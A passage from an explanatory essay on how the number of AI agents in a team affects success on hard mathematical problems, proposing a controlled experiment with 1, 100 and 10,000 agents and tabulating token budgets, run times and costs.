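| 20% | 89.3% | 69.3 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 49.9 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 10.0 |

As models improve on a fixed task, the gain from adding agents first grows and then shrinks. Current models are far past the point of greatest gain on GSM8K but may only now be approaching it on problems that earlier models could not solve. Kim and colleagues' rough threshold of 45% describes only the stage where the gain shrinks.

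Stronger models may also be better at running teams, since an orchestrator has to divide a job sensibly, write clear briefs and notice bad reports. Agents in Google's team design built an operating system when they ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not when they ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The successful Fermat team used a model that Anthropic calls roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, but it also had the Prove2Me platform, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

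Better models also make larger jobs worth attempting. Dividing millions of lines of Lean among many agents makes sense only if each agent can reliably finish its part. A single agent could therefore become enough for today's tasks, while laboratories use even larger teams for new ones.

### The same problem with 1, 100 and 10,000 agents

To separate these causes, researchers could give the same problem to 1, 100 and 10,000 agents, keeping the model and total number of tokens the same, and repeat each run many times. They would write all prompts in advance and set rules for later decisions, such as when to combine findings, so that nobody could give a promising team extra help. They would use Lean to check whether each run had succeeded.

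Choosing the budget is the difficult part. The table uses the estimated speed of 95 tokens a second and the approximate budgets of three results from 2026. The Euler budget is an estimate based on 100 agents working for 50 hours at that speed.

| Total output tokens | 1 agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 million (zeta zeros) | 4 days | 54 minutes, 310,000 tokens each | 33 seconds, 3,100 tokens each |
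| 1.7 billion (Euler) | 7 months | 50 hours, 17 million tokens each | 30 minutes, 170,000 tokens each |
| 130 billion (Navier–Stokes) | 43 years | 5 months, 1.3 billion tokens each | 38 hours, 13 million tokens each |

The smallest budget would let each of the 10,000 agents write only about 2,300 words, and a single agent would need decades to use the largest. Of the three, only the Euler budget would let teams of every size do serious work within a year, although 10,000 agents would have little time to build on one another's findings.

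Willison calculates that OpenAI's whole September effort would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, one run with the Euler budget would cost about $85,000. If a single agent succeeded in 20% of its runs and a team of 100 in 60%, researchers would need about 23 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding 23 runs of the largest team would bring the cost of the experiment to about $5.9 million, slightly less than the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would have cost at the same price. Metz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who called the September run a "very expensive process" but added that such costs tend to fall.

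Further runs could isolate the other causes. Running a hundred agents that can't communicate would show how much of the result comes from repeated attempts alone. Runs with a weaker model would measure the model's contribution, and runs in which a mathematician can intervene would measure the value of guidance. The single agent should be able to keep notes and clear its context window, and the software should make it continue until it finds a proof or uses its whole budget.

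The choice of problem could also bias the result. The Euler problem would favour 100 agents, because a team of about that size has already solved it. Open problems would avoid this bias, but researchers would learn little if no team solved them. They could instead use recently solved problems, including some first solved by single agents, some by teams of agents and some by people without AI. The model and the stored copy of the internet that the agents could read would both have to predate the solutions.
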